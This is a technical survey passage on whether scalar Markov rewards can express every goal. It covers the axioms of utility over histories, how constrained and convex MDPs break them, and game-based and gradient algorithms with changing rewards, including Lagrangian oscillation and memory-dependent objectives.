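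- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
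- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step t to any two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that they hold exactly when the designer ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. This function assigns a number to each complete history, and that number need not break down into rewards for separate steps.

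The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues introduced, makes that possible. To state it without assuming a utility function, they compare two mixtures. Let t·A be the distribution that results from putting step t in front of every history drawn from A. The first mixture gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise. The designer must be indifferent between them. In terms of utilities, this means

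u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

When γ(t) = 1, both mixtures give the agent an even chance of each of the two histories, and the designer does not mind which one comes after the extra step.

Their theorem states that all five axioms hold exactly when the utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

with u equal to 0 for the empty history. Here r is a Markov reward, because r(t) depends only on the step t. To derive this form from the axioms, let B be the empty history and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. The equation above then becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t) u(A). In the other direction, if u has this form, u(t·A) − γ(t) u(A) equals r(t) whatever A is, and the fifth axiom follows. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

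They also give an efficient method for recovering the reward and the discount from a designer's preferences. The method sorts short histories from worst to best and, for each one in between, finds the mixture of the best and worst that is equally good. It then finds the discount by comparing one occurrence of a step with two in a row. If one is worth 1 and two are worth 1.9, the discount for that step is 0.9.

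### How the discount enters

The discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, whereas a standard MDP uses a constant γ. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived variable discounts from seven axioms. Pitis defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy, not over histories. A history that narrowly avoids a dangerous region does not show what the agent would have done there. Four of the axioms are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Another, dynamic consistency, requires a designer to rank plans the same way just before and just after the agent takes an action.

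To show that a fixed discount is too restrictive, Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that change paths, and proves that no three-state MDP with a fixed discount matches all seven values. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the four mixed routes give the high path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path ranks above the high path instead of below it.

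The reversal happens because a fixed discount links two separate judgements. The utility lost by staying one more step before jumping determines the reward for that step, and that reward determines the value of staying forever. Giving each path its own discount removes this link.

Under Pitis's axioms, a fixed discount is always enough when only optimal behavior matters. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s) the utility of acting optimally from state s. For any fixed discount γ below 1, the reward U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)], where s′ is the next state, gives every state-action pair the right optimal value. As in the cliff example, this reward may still rank suboptimal policies wrongly.

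Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add memorylessness to the first four axioms. It requires that the designer's ranking of futures not depend on how the agent reached its current state. They prove that each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier, which scales the utility of everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards. This still covers ordinary discounting, which can be modelled as a probability that the interaction ends after each step. Their strongest axiom requires that only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility of a history is then the difference in a function φ between those two states.

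Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom generalises memorylessness and additivity. Given the other four axioms, memorylessness is the same condition but allows γ(t) to exceed 1, and additivity is the case where γ(t) is always 1.

Researchers disagree about whether a multiplier above 1 makes sense. Earlier work in economics ruled it out by assuming that every sequence of steps has a bounded utility, because repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 would make utilities grow without limit. Pitis replies that a designer need not evaluate sequences that cannot occur, such as a chess game in which a player repeats the same pawn move every turn. On this view, a multiplier can exceed 1 at some steps as long as future rewards are discounted over the long run.

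### How constraints break the axioms

Each outcome is a pair of numbers, the main reward followed by the constraint reward. The constraint is that the expected constraint reward must be at least 0. The designer prefers any distribution that meets the constraint to any that does not. If both or neither do, the designer prefers the one with more main reward.

To see that this breaks independence, let A = (0, 0), B = (2, −1) and C = (0, 1). A meets the constraint and B does not, so A is better. Mixing each equally with C gives

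½A + ½C = (0, 0.5) and ½B + ½C = (1, 0).

Both mixtures meet the constraint, since the surplus in C offsets the violation in B. The second mixture has more main reward, so the preference reverses.

Continuity fails as well. The designer prefers (2, 0) to (1, 0), and (1, 0) to (0, −1), which violates the constraint. Continuity requires some mixture of (2, 0) and (0, −1) to be exactly as good as (1, 0). But any chance of (0, −1) makes the average constraint reward negative, so the mixture is worse than (1, 0). With no chance of it, the result is (2, 0), which is better. Bowling and colleagues make the same two arguments with histories from a small environment, though one of their histories has to meet the constraint in the first argument and violate it in the second.

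The table shows which axioms the rankings above satisfy, leaving aside the degenerate exceptions.

| Ranking | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Holds | Holds |
| Lexicographic | Holds | Fails |
| Max-min | Fails | Holds |
| Number of thresholds met | Fails | Can fail with two or more thresholds |
| Constrained | Fails | Fails |

A constraint can be softened, for example by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the violation of the average limit. This restores continuity but not independence, because the objective is still not linear in d.

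Strictly convex objectives also break independence. Suppose a designer who wants to minimize f is indifferent between two different occupancy measures, d₁ and d₂, because f gives them the same value. Mixing each equally with d₂ turns d₁ into their midpoint and leaves d₂ unchanged. Independence requires the designer to be indifferent between the midpoint and d₂, but the designer prefers the midpoint because strict convexity makes f lower there. For example, if an agent should spread its time evenly between A and B, always choosing A is as bad as always choosing B, and a mixture is better than either.

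The argument needs two different occupancy measures with the same value of f. If K has two or more dimensions and f is continuous, such a pair always exists. In one dimension there may be none. For example, with only actions A and B, the squared distance from an expert who always chooses A falls as the agent chooses A more often, so a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives the same ranking. As shown earlier, no reward gives the same ranking when there is a third action.

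Even if an objective violates an axiom, some reward may still have the right optimum in a particular environment, as in the three-action example. The axioms apply to all distributions over histories, including those that no policy in the environment can produce.

### What memory can repair

If only the fifth axiom fails, a reward that may depend on the past can still represent the preference. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for step t after history h as the resulting change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). These changes add up to the utility of the complete history. Putting the relevant part of the history into the agent's state turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning.

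Suppose a robot should visit the kitchen once and the library once, and further visits are worth nothing. After it visits the kitchen, the difference in value between another kitchen visit and no visit drops to zero, while the difference between a library visit and no visit stays the same. The fifth axiom requires both differences to be scaled by the same factor, so it fails. Two bits of memory, one for each room, fix this. The task of taking different actions in two states also becomes expressible once the state records the previous action. In general, the reward may need the complete history, which Bowling and colleagues note may be too much for an agent or observer with limited memory.

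Making the reward depend on history does not help when independence fails. The expected return is still an average over histories, so the return of a mixture is the average of the returns of its parts, as independence requires. In Szepesvári's two-room example, only the first step counts, so there is no history for the reward to depend on, yet the best policy may still have to randomise.

Skalse and Abate suggest that under max-min ranking, the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has received so far. This can be true when each run must be balanced separately. When the ranking uses only expected returns, memory gives no advantage because it does not enlarge K.

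Memory sometimes allows a workaround. If the one-state agent has to choose A half the time in the long run, a designer can record its last action and reward it for switching. The agent then alternates between A and B, which meets the requirement. But this goal is stricter than the original because it requires balance within every run. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step also meets the original requirement, but it gets a lower return.

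### Irrational goals or narrow axioms

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. Their theorem only specifies what the reward hypothesis requires, so they present this conclusion as neither refuting nor confirming the hypothesis. The theorem does not settle whether a goal that breaks independence is defective, which is a question about rationality.

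Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a standard argument for independence. In it, someone has already tossed a coin to decide between C and the designer's choice of A or B, but has not revealed the result. The designer gets C if the coin landed heads and their choice if it landed tails. The choice matters only after tails, so a designer who prefers A to B should choose A.

Constraints on averages conflict with this reasoning. With the numbers above, the best plan before the toss is to choose B = (2, −1), because the surplus in C offsets B's violation of the constraint. If the coin lands tails and the designer reconsiders, C is no longer possible, so B violates the constraint and only A = (0, 0) is permitted. Bowling and colleagues formulate a weaker axiom, sequential consistency, which requires that the better way to continue from some point not depend on pasts that did not happen. They find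 this axiom much harder to reject than independence, and constrained MDPs violate it too.

One can reply that a limit on an average is supposed to take other cases into account. If a company caps the average battery use of 1,000 robots, one robot's allowance can reasonably depend on how much the others use. However, treating the fleet as a single agent makes this example fit the axioms. The total battery use is then a fact about one history, and a reward that tracks it can express the cap. The reply is stronger when there is only one run and the designer limits the probability of an accident to 1%, for instance because a regulator requires it. The limit then averages over runs that are merely possible, so no record of actual events can replace the average.

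Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the axioms are too narrow for living things. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives, such as hunger, thirst and temperature, into one number, and that the state can record how the importance of each drive changes with context. But they say an animal has to keep these quantities within lethal limits, not maximise them. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget, which is a constrained MDP.

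The example works for a cap on the probability of death, which is an average over possible lives. It works less well for the lethal limits themselves, because an animal dies if its own temperature rises too high, whatever the average over possible lives. Such a limit resembles a ban, which a large penalty can often enforce.

The same distinction bears on the thesis of David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues that reward maximisation is enough for intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* replied that several rewards are a better foundation. Skalse and Abate describe that reply as relying on qualitative arguments and biological evidence, and as partly concerned with feasibility and safety. Their theorem supports it on a narrower point, that no single reward can express some goals defined by several rewards. But the theorem does not refute the original thesis, because an agent could become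 intelligent by maximising one reward in a rich environment, and learn to work within budgets along the way, even if that reward does not express every goal people might want to give it.

Vector rewards, which give the agent several numbers at each step, avoid the need for fixed weights. With Miura's thresholds, they can express tasks that no single reward can, such as taking different actions in two states. For deterministic policies with distinct occupancy measures, the designer needs at most one reward for each unacceptable policy. For example, four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies. A designer who accepts only two of them might need up to 79 rewards, though one reward can often exclude many policies at once.

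Vector rewards also have limits. Thresholds cannot allow two policies but forbid a mixture of them, because every mixture of their occupancy measures also meets the thresholds. Miura also leaves open which acceptable policy the agent should choose. Any rule for choosing has to compare the returns, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem it either amounts to a weighted sum or ranks policies in a way that no single reward can. Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that if only continuity is dropped, preferences correspond to utilities with several components, compared lexicographically.

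Completeness raises a different objection, which applies even when the designer has no constraints. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a coin, but someone who cannot compare a happier society with a more just one may remain undecided after a small improvement to either. A reward gives every history a number, so it cannot represent this indecision.

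Hamidi and Deacon make a related argument from evolution. Grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and neither is better on any common scale. This is a reason to doubt that evolution maximises a single quantity, but it does not show that a designer's preferences about one agent must be incomplete.

A designer can always fill the gaps in an incomplete preference by choosing weights. But Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a partly specified goal can usually be completed in more than one way, and different completions can lead to different behaviour. Choosing a reward then settles questions that the designer had left open. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends that researchers check which of the five axioms a goal satisfies before writing it as a reward, and that they stay open to other ways of stating goals. It does not conclude that they should give up rewards.

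## Rewards that change during training

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* shows in its Lemma 1 that some convex objectives have no equivalent fixed reward. The title is consistent with this result because the paper lets the reward change during training. Zahavy and colleagues prove that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can serve as a subroutine for solving a convex MDP, as long as a second algorithm supplies it with a suitable new reward in each round. The agent still receives one number per step, but the intended behaviour comes from averaging over the rounds, and the policy from the last round may be far from it.

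### A convex function and its tangents

The method rests on Fenchel duality, which describes a convex function by its tangent planes instead of its values. Let y be a vector with one number for each state-action pair. The Fenchel conjugate of f is

f*(y) = max over all vectors d of [⟨y, d⟩ − f(d)].

As a function of d, the expression ⟨y, d⟩ − f*(y) is a plane with slope y that touches the graph of f from below. At any point d, the highest of these planes reaches the graph itself, so

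f(d) = max over y of [⟨y, d⟩ − f*(y)].

If f is differentiable, the plane that touches the graph at d has slope ∇f(d). For example, if the agent has to match an expert's occupancy measure d_E and f(d) = ½‖d − d_E‖², then f*(y) = ⟨y, d_E⟩ + ½‖y‖² and the slope at d is d − d_E.

Write L(d, y) for ⟨y, d⟩ − f*(y). The convex objective becomes

min f(d) = min over d in K of max over y of L(d, y).

This is a zero-sum game between two algorithms. The policy player chooses d to minimize L, and the cost player chooses y to maximize it. When y is fixed, f*(y) is constant, so the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −y. The value of the game is the same whichever player moves first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. But training on the optimal y alone would not be enough, because unintended policies can earn the same reward as the intended one, as they do under an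 optimal Lagrange multiplier.

### The algorithm, round by round

Zahavy and colleagues adapt a general method for solving such games. The designer picks a number of rounds N and an algorithm for each player. In round k:

1. The cost player computes a cost vector yᵏ from the occupancy measures d¹, …, dᵏ⁻¹ of the earlier rounds.
2. The policy player trains on the reward −yᵏ and returns a policy with occupancy measure dᵏ.

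After round N, the output is the average occupancy measure d̄ = (d¹ + … + dᴺ)/N.

A simple cost player is "follow the leader", which picks the cost vector y that would have done best against all the earlier rounds together. This y is ∇f at the running average of the occupancy measures. Another option, online mirror descent, takes a limited step from the previous cost vector. The policy player can solve each reinforcement learning problem completely, which is called a best response, or make a single update before the next round. For practical problems, Zahavy and colleagues recommend using the gradient as the cost, with whichever reinforcement learning algorithm already works well in the domain.

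Suppose the one-state agent should choose A 70% of the time, so d_E = (0.7, 0.3). If f(d) = ½‖d − d_E‖² and follow the leader sets the rewards, each round's reward vector is d_E minus the average of the agent's past choices. The agent chooses A first, then the action with the higher reward in each later round.

| Round | Reward for A | Reward for B | Action | Share of A so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
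| 1 | – | – | A | 1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.3 | B | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | A | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.03 | A | 0.75 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | B | 0.6 |

B earns more when the share of A is above the 0.7 target, and A earns more when it is below. In rounds 6 to 10 the agent plays A, A, B, A, A, which brings the share to exactly 0.7. The number of times the agent has chosen A never differs from 70% of the rounds by more than 0.7, so after N rounds the share is within 0.7/N of the target.

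### Regret and the average policy

The general guarantee uses each player's average regret, which is the difference between the player's average loss and the average loss of the single choice that would have been best in hindsight. Let the cost player's average regret after N rounds be at most δ and the policy player's at most ε, and let d* be an optimal occupancy measure. The guarantee follows in three steps.

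1. The average of L(dᵏ, yᵏ) over the rounds is at least the average of L(dᵏ, y) minus δ, for every fixed y. Since L is linear in d, the average of L(dᵏ, y) equals L(d̄, y), and the largest value of L(d̄, y) over y is f(d̄).
2. The average of L(dᵏ, yᵏ) is at most the average of L(d*, yᵏ) plus ε. No L(d*, yᵏ) exceeds f(d*), because the planes lie below the graph.
3. Together these give f(d̄) ≤ f(d*) + δ + ε.

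A policy player that gives a best response has no regret, because it chooses after seeing the cost. Standard cost players have average regret of order 1/√N after N rounds, so the average occupancy measure comes within O(1/√N) of the optimum. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds. Some combinations of players converge faster, as in the one-state example. The analysis assumes bounded cost vectors, which needs some care when the objective is entropy.

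The proof bounds f at d̄ but not at dᴺ. In the example, the agent chooses only A or only B in any given round, so f is 0.09 or 0.49 for every individual policy, however long training lasts. To obtain the average behaviour, the designer can keep all N policies and pick one at random at the start of each run. This mixture has exactly the occupancy measure d̄, although each run follows only one policy. In a small environment, the designer can instead divide d̄ by its state totals to get one memoryless policy. Neither option suits large neural networks, because storing thousands of them takes a lot of memory and the designer cannot write down their occupancy measures. Averaging the networks' parameters does not solve the problem, because the resulting policy may not have the occupancy measure d̄.

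### Exploration, imitation and constraints

Several separately developed methods are versions of this game. When the cost player follows the leader and the policy player gives a best response, the algorithm is the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation. Each step finds the corner of K that is best for the reward −∇f(d̄) and moves the running average towards it. The average always stays in K, so the algorithm doesn't need to check the flow equations.

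Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, used Frank–Wolfe to make an agent explore without any external reward. Their method calls a planning algorithm that finds a good policy for whatever reward it receives. They prove that the whole procedure needs only a reasonable amount of data and computation in small environments. When the objective is the entropy of state-action occupancies, the reward is −log d̄(s, a), up to a constant, so it is highest for the state-action pairs the agent has used least.

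In the two-room environment with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent has spent one round always staying in the left room and one round going to the right room at once. The running average is (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), and the rewards are 0.69 for staying, 3.00 for going and 0.80 for being in the right room. Going at once earns 1.02 per step and always staying earns 0.69, so the agent goes. It has now gone in two-thirds of the rounds, and under the new rewards going earns 0.73 per step and staying earns 1.10, so it stays. The share of rounds in which it goes settles near 0.58, the mixture with the highest entropy. If the door starts to stick, the designer has to retrain the agent but can leave f as it is.

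Entropy also shows why bounded rewards matter. If the agent only stays in the first round, the other two occupancies are zero and their rewards are infinite. Later papers add a small constant inside the logarithm, which keeps the rewards finite and changes the optimum only slightly.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed two algorithms for apprenticeship learning, in which an agent imitates an expert from demonstrations. Zahavy and colleagues identify one, the projection algorithm, as essentially Frank–Wolfe with the reward d_E − d̄. The other, the max-margin algorithm, is a "fully corrective" variant that in each round chooses the best weights for all the earlier policies instead of averaging them equally. In the one-state example, it finishes after two rounds, because once it has one policy for A and one for B, it can weight them 0.7 and 0.3. On a polytope, this variant's error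 shrinks by a constant factor per round if f is smooth and strongly convex, which fits Abbeel and Ng's observation that max-margin converged faster in practice.

A more recent imitation method, GAIL, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. The classifier is the cost player, and its outputs change as the agent improves. DIAYN, a method for learning diverse skills, uses nearly the same kind of classifier but rewards skills that are easy to tell apart. According to Zahavy and colleagues, the two methods share an objective function, which GAIL minimises and DIAYN maximises, so only GAIL's problem is convex.

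In a constrained MDP, the cost player controls the Lagrange multiplier λ. It raises λ when the agent's return under r₁ falls short of the threshold c and lowers it, though never below zero, when the agent has slack:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − ⟨r₁, d⟩)),

where η is a step size. The agent's reward in the next round is r₀ + λr₁. Zahavy and colleagues also extend the game to problems in which both the objective and the constraints are convex functions of d.

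### Following the gradient directly

A designer who wants a single stochastic policy can adjust it gradually instead of computing a new best response in each round. Suppose the parameters θ determine the policy and hence its occupancy measure d. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to θ equals the gradient of an ordinary expected return whose reward is held fixed at the current value of ∇f(d). Researchers call this temporary reward a pseudo-reward. A policy gradient algorithm can therefore improve f if it recomputes the pseudo-reward as the policy changes.

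For the 70% target, suppose the agent updates its probability x of choosing A by gradient descent on (x − 0.7)², with a step size of one quarter. Starting from x = 1, it moves to 0.85, 0.775 and about 0.74, halving the error each time. The pseudo-rewards for A and B approach each other as x approaches 0.7, so the steps shrink and the policy itself converges.

Computing ∇f(d) normally requires an estimate of d, which is hard to get in a large environment. Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating d by using the conjugate of the utility. Their variational policy gradient theorem expresses the gradient as the solution of a small min–max problem that involves only ordinary returns and their gradients. With n sampled episodes, the error in the estimated gradient is of order 1/√n and depends on how smooth the utility is rather than on the number of states.

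The objective is not a convex function of the policy, so gradient steps could get stuck at a poor local optimum. Zhang and colleagues show that this cannot happen if each policy corresponds to exactly one occupancy measure and small changes in the occupancy measure require only small changes in the policy. The straight path towards the optimum in K then translates into a path of improving policies, which they call hidden convexity. It holds for a policy stored as a table of action probabilities if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. The error then falls as 1/t after t steps, or exponentially for strongly concave utilities.

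These rates assume accurate gradients. Zahavy and colleagues object that each gradient step requires solving a new min–max problem, which the convergence proof assumes is solved exactly but the practical algorithm solves only approximately. Their own method uses a single game throughout training, and the policy player can be almost any algorithm.

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* uses a mean-field game, based on a result by Matthieu Geist and colleagues, in which rewards also change. The policies from past rounds can be seen as the population, and each new policy as a new player's response to the current mix. The solution is an equilibrium of the game, but the game does not by itself provide a way to reach it.

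### Why Lagrangian methods oscillate

Engineers who adjust a multiplier during training usually deploy the final network, although the basic theory covers only the average of the policies produced along the way. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) show how this can fail. They trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

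Szepesvári's one-state problem of minimising x subject to x ≥ ½ shows where the swings come from. Its Lagrangian is x + λ(½ − x), and the solution is x = ½ with λ = 1. Let u = ½ − x and v = λ − 1 be the distances from the solution. The Lagrangian then becomes ½ + uv, which the agent minimises over u while the cost player maximises it over v. If both take gradient steps of size η, then

u ← u − ηv and v ← v + ηu.

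Squaring and adding shows that u² + v² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. Each step is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the two players circle around it and drift outwards. In the real problem, x must stay between 0 and 1, and the agent ends up cycling between breaking the constraint and satisfying it by more than it requires.

Szepesvári argues that part of the trouble is how fast each variable changes. Solving the constrained problem means minimising Φ(x), the largest value of the Lagrangian over all λ. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of Φ is the partial gradient of the Lagrangian at the maximising λ. Gradient steps on the policy therefore follow the gradient of Φ as long as λ has time to reach its maximising value after each one, so the policy should change slowly and λ quickly. If the speeds are reversed, the policy becomes a best response to each new λ.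 Here that means choosing A always or never, so the policy jumps from one extreme to the other whenever λ crosses 1.

He simulated both versions, using steps of 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one. In each version, only the slow variable converged to its optimal value. When the multiplier is slow, it converges to λ* = 1, but the policy keeps oscillating. Nearly all the papers he knew that used two speeds updated the multiplier slowly. He acknowledged that his own recommendation was incomplete. The conditions of Danskin's theorem do not hold for this Lagrangian, he had seen no full analysis of the method, and even in this tiny example the policy oscillated and converged slowly.

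Moskovitz and colleagues use a different remedy, called optimistic updates. Each player replaces its current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the example above, this gives

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − η(2vₖ − vₖ₋₁) and vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + η(2uₖ − uₖ₋₁).

The correction predicts the opponent's next move by extrapolating from the latest change. It bends the circular path inwards, and both variables converge to the solution.

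Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic, while leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, is not enough in general, because in some games an optimistic player and an ordinary one keep cycling. When both players are optimistic and the step sizes are small enough, the last policy and multiplier converge to a solution of the constrained MDP. The theorem gives a convergence rate only for games with extra curvature, which the Lagrangian of a constrained MDP lacks because it is linear in each player's variable. In their experiments, the method stopped the oscillation in small environments and with neural networks.

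### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Work from 2026 makes the guarantees more useful, though each result depends on its own assumptions. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* criticises averaged guarantees because slack in one round can offset a large violation in another, so the constraint can hold on average while many individual policies break it. It also objects that the average policy is hard to construct for neural networks.

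To fix this, the paper drops the multiplier and subtracts β times the square of the violation from the objective. This penalty is a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure, unlike the fixed penalty on a reward, which fails for budgets. When the agent minimises x subject to x ≥ ½, the penalised objective is x + β(½ − x)² for x below ½, and its only minimum is at x = ½ − 1/(2β). With β = 50, the agent chooses A 49% of the time. The penalty gives A an extra reward of 2β(½ − x), which equals 1 at the minimum, the same as λ*. Unlike λ*, this extra reward shrinks if the agent chooses A more often and grows if it chooses A less often, which keeps the policy at the minimum.

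Wolf, Fatkhullin and He prove that the last policy comes within ε of the best achievable entropy and breaks the constraint by at most ε, both in expectation. This takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ sampled trajectories, ignoring logarithms, so halving the error could take 64 times as much data. They expect that fewer trajectories are actually needed. The proof applies to finite environments and assumes smooth objectives, strong duality and a locally one-to-one relation between parameters and occupancy measures. A large neural network generally violates the last assumption because many parameter settings produce the same policy.

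In a grid world, the penalty method kept the violation below 0.01 at 92% of checkpoints over the last 1,000 training epochs, compared with 51% for a tuned algorithm that adjusts a multiplier. On a continuous task that the theorem does not cover, where the agent swings up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far, the figures were 94% and 53%.

Lin and colleagues keep the averaged output but reduce the data it needs. In 2021, Zahavy and colleagues conjectured that reusing data from earlier rounds would reduce the number of samples from order ε⁻³ to order ε⁻². Old data come from old policies, but the pseudo-reward depends on what the current policy does, so Lin and colleagues work backwards through the time steps, using old transitions to predict where the current policy would lead. They need about ε⁻² trajectories, or ε⁻⁴ if they collect fresh data in each round. These rates hold for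 environments with a fixed horizon whose transitions are linear in known features, and for smooth utilities whose gradient for each state-action pair depends only on the occupancy of that pair. The ε⁻² result also includes an error that depends on how well the features can represent the policies. The guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from all the rounds.

Both papers allow violations during training, which is unacceptable if the agent learns on a real machine. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that balance several objectives under safety limits. With high probability, every policy that its algorithm runs satisfies the limits on expected cost. After T episodes, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures and divides by the state totals to produce a single safe policy, whose error is of order 1/√T. The environment must be finite,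 and the designer must already have a policy that satisfies every limit by a margin, such as a very cautious driving program, and know its costs. If neither the policy nor its costs are known, the algorithm can learn them first, but it then violates the limits by a total amount that does not grow with T.

Guarantees for more general problems are weaker. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy against an adversary that picks the worst utility from a given set. Constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the set contains the possible Lagrange multipliers. Their main algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K after K iterations, but only to a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement, so better policies may exist elsewhere. The theorem also requires the utility to be strongly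 concave in the quantity the adversary controls. A Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers, so the theorem does not cover ordinary constrained problems, even though they fit the framework. A second algorithm reaches approximate stationary points without this requirement.

### Is reward enough after all?

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can point out that the agent in all these methods learns from only one number per step. Moskovitz and colleagues say constrained problems can be solved by merging the constraints and the task into one reward that changes over time. If the hypothesis is only that a scalar signal is enough to train an agent, the results support it for convex objectives.

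Sutton's version is stronger because it identifies the goal with maximising the expected sum of the signal the agent receives. Here, maximising that sum is not the goal. In the 70% example, both actions earn 0 once the running share of A reaches 0.7. An agent that held the share at 0.6 would earn 0.1 for each A and −0.1 for each B, averaging 0.02 per round indefinitely. It would therefore earn more total reward than an agent that stayed at the target. The algorithm works because the policy player treats each round's reward as fixed and does not plan how its behaviour will affect later rewards.

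The function f defines the designer's goal. The rewards depend on both f and the agent's behaviour so far, so they can favour B in one round and A in the next while the goal stays the same. Adding the running average or the multiplier to the agent's state would make the reward a fixed function again, but it would also change the decision problem.

Szepesvári reaches a similar conclusion in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. He finds the hypothesis limiting for problems with constraints on expected returns, but he takes the success of rewards that change during training as support for the hypothesis as research advice. Methods developed for a single reward became the inner part of methods for harder goals, so it made sense to understand the simpler problem first.

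## Memory, and objectives judged on a single episode

The algorithms of the previous section change the reward between rounds of training. A reward can also change within an episode if it depends on what the agent has already done. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state shows only current requests and deliveries, this reward is not Markov. Adding one bit to the state to record whether a request is outstanding makes it Markov.

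Memory does not enlarge the polytope K, so it cannot improve the best value of an objective that depends only on the expected occupancy measure. But agents with the same expected occupancies can behave very differently within each episode, and memory gives an agent more options for how to behave within an episode. So it matters whether a designer cares about the average over many episodes or about each episode separately.

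### One function, two objectives

Suppose every episode lasts T steps, and let d̂ be the share of those steps that one episode spends on each state-action pair. The value of d̂ varies from episode to episode, and its expectation is the occupancy measure d (here without discounting). A designer with a function f could want to optimise either of two things:

- f(d), which averages the episodes and then applies f
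- E[f(d̂)], which applies f to each episode and then averages

The two are equal when f is linear. They differ for entropy, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

| Policy | Episodes | Entropy of the expected occupancy | Average entropy per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at each step | AA, AB, BA, BB | log 2 | ½ log 2 |
| Toss a coin once and repeat the action | AA, BB | log 2 | 0 |
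| Alternate | AB | log 2 | log 2 |

All three policies use A half the time on average, but only the alternating agent uses both actions in every episode. A memoryless agent that chooses A with probability x uses both actions with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most ½. To alternate, the agent needs to track its first action or at least the step number. The step number is enough here only because nothing is random. If a fault made the first action random, an agent on a fixed schedule would repeat that action half the time, while an agent that remembered it would always choose the other.

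A reward can represent the per-episode objective exactly. If P(h) is the probability of the history h, then

E[f(d̂)] = Σₕ P(h) f(d̂ₕ),

which is linear in P. Put the history into the agent's state, pay f(d̂ₕ) at the last step and nothing before, and the expected return equals the objective for every policy. In the example, the reward is log 2 after AB or BA and 0 after AA or BB.

The same step fails for f(d) because f(Σₕ P(h) d̂ₕ) is generally not linear in P. Memory cannot change this. Even under a history-dependent reward, the return of a mixture of policies is the average of their returns, but its expected occupancy can have higher entropy than that of any policy in the mixture.

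A designer who wants high entropy in expectation could still use the per-episode reward, since alternating maximises both objectives, but this fails with three steps. The most even split in a three-step episode is 2–1, with entropy 0.64, so an agent that always plays A, A, B is optimal for the per-episode reward. Its expected occupancy also has entropy 0.64, whereas tossing a coin between A, A, B and A, B, B would give 0.69. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, even when the state contains the history, and no deterministic policy can divide three steps evenly. Therefore, no reward makes all its optimal policies reach 0.69.

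### What the state has to record

Remembering the complete history is always enough, but the agent usually needs far less. Two histories can be treated as the same state if they end in the same environment state and every continuation earns the same rewards after both. Besides the environment state, the coffee robot needs to remember only one bit. For per-episode entropy, the agent needs to remember how many times each action or state has occurred.

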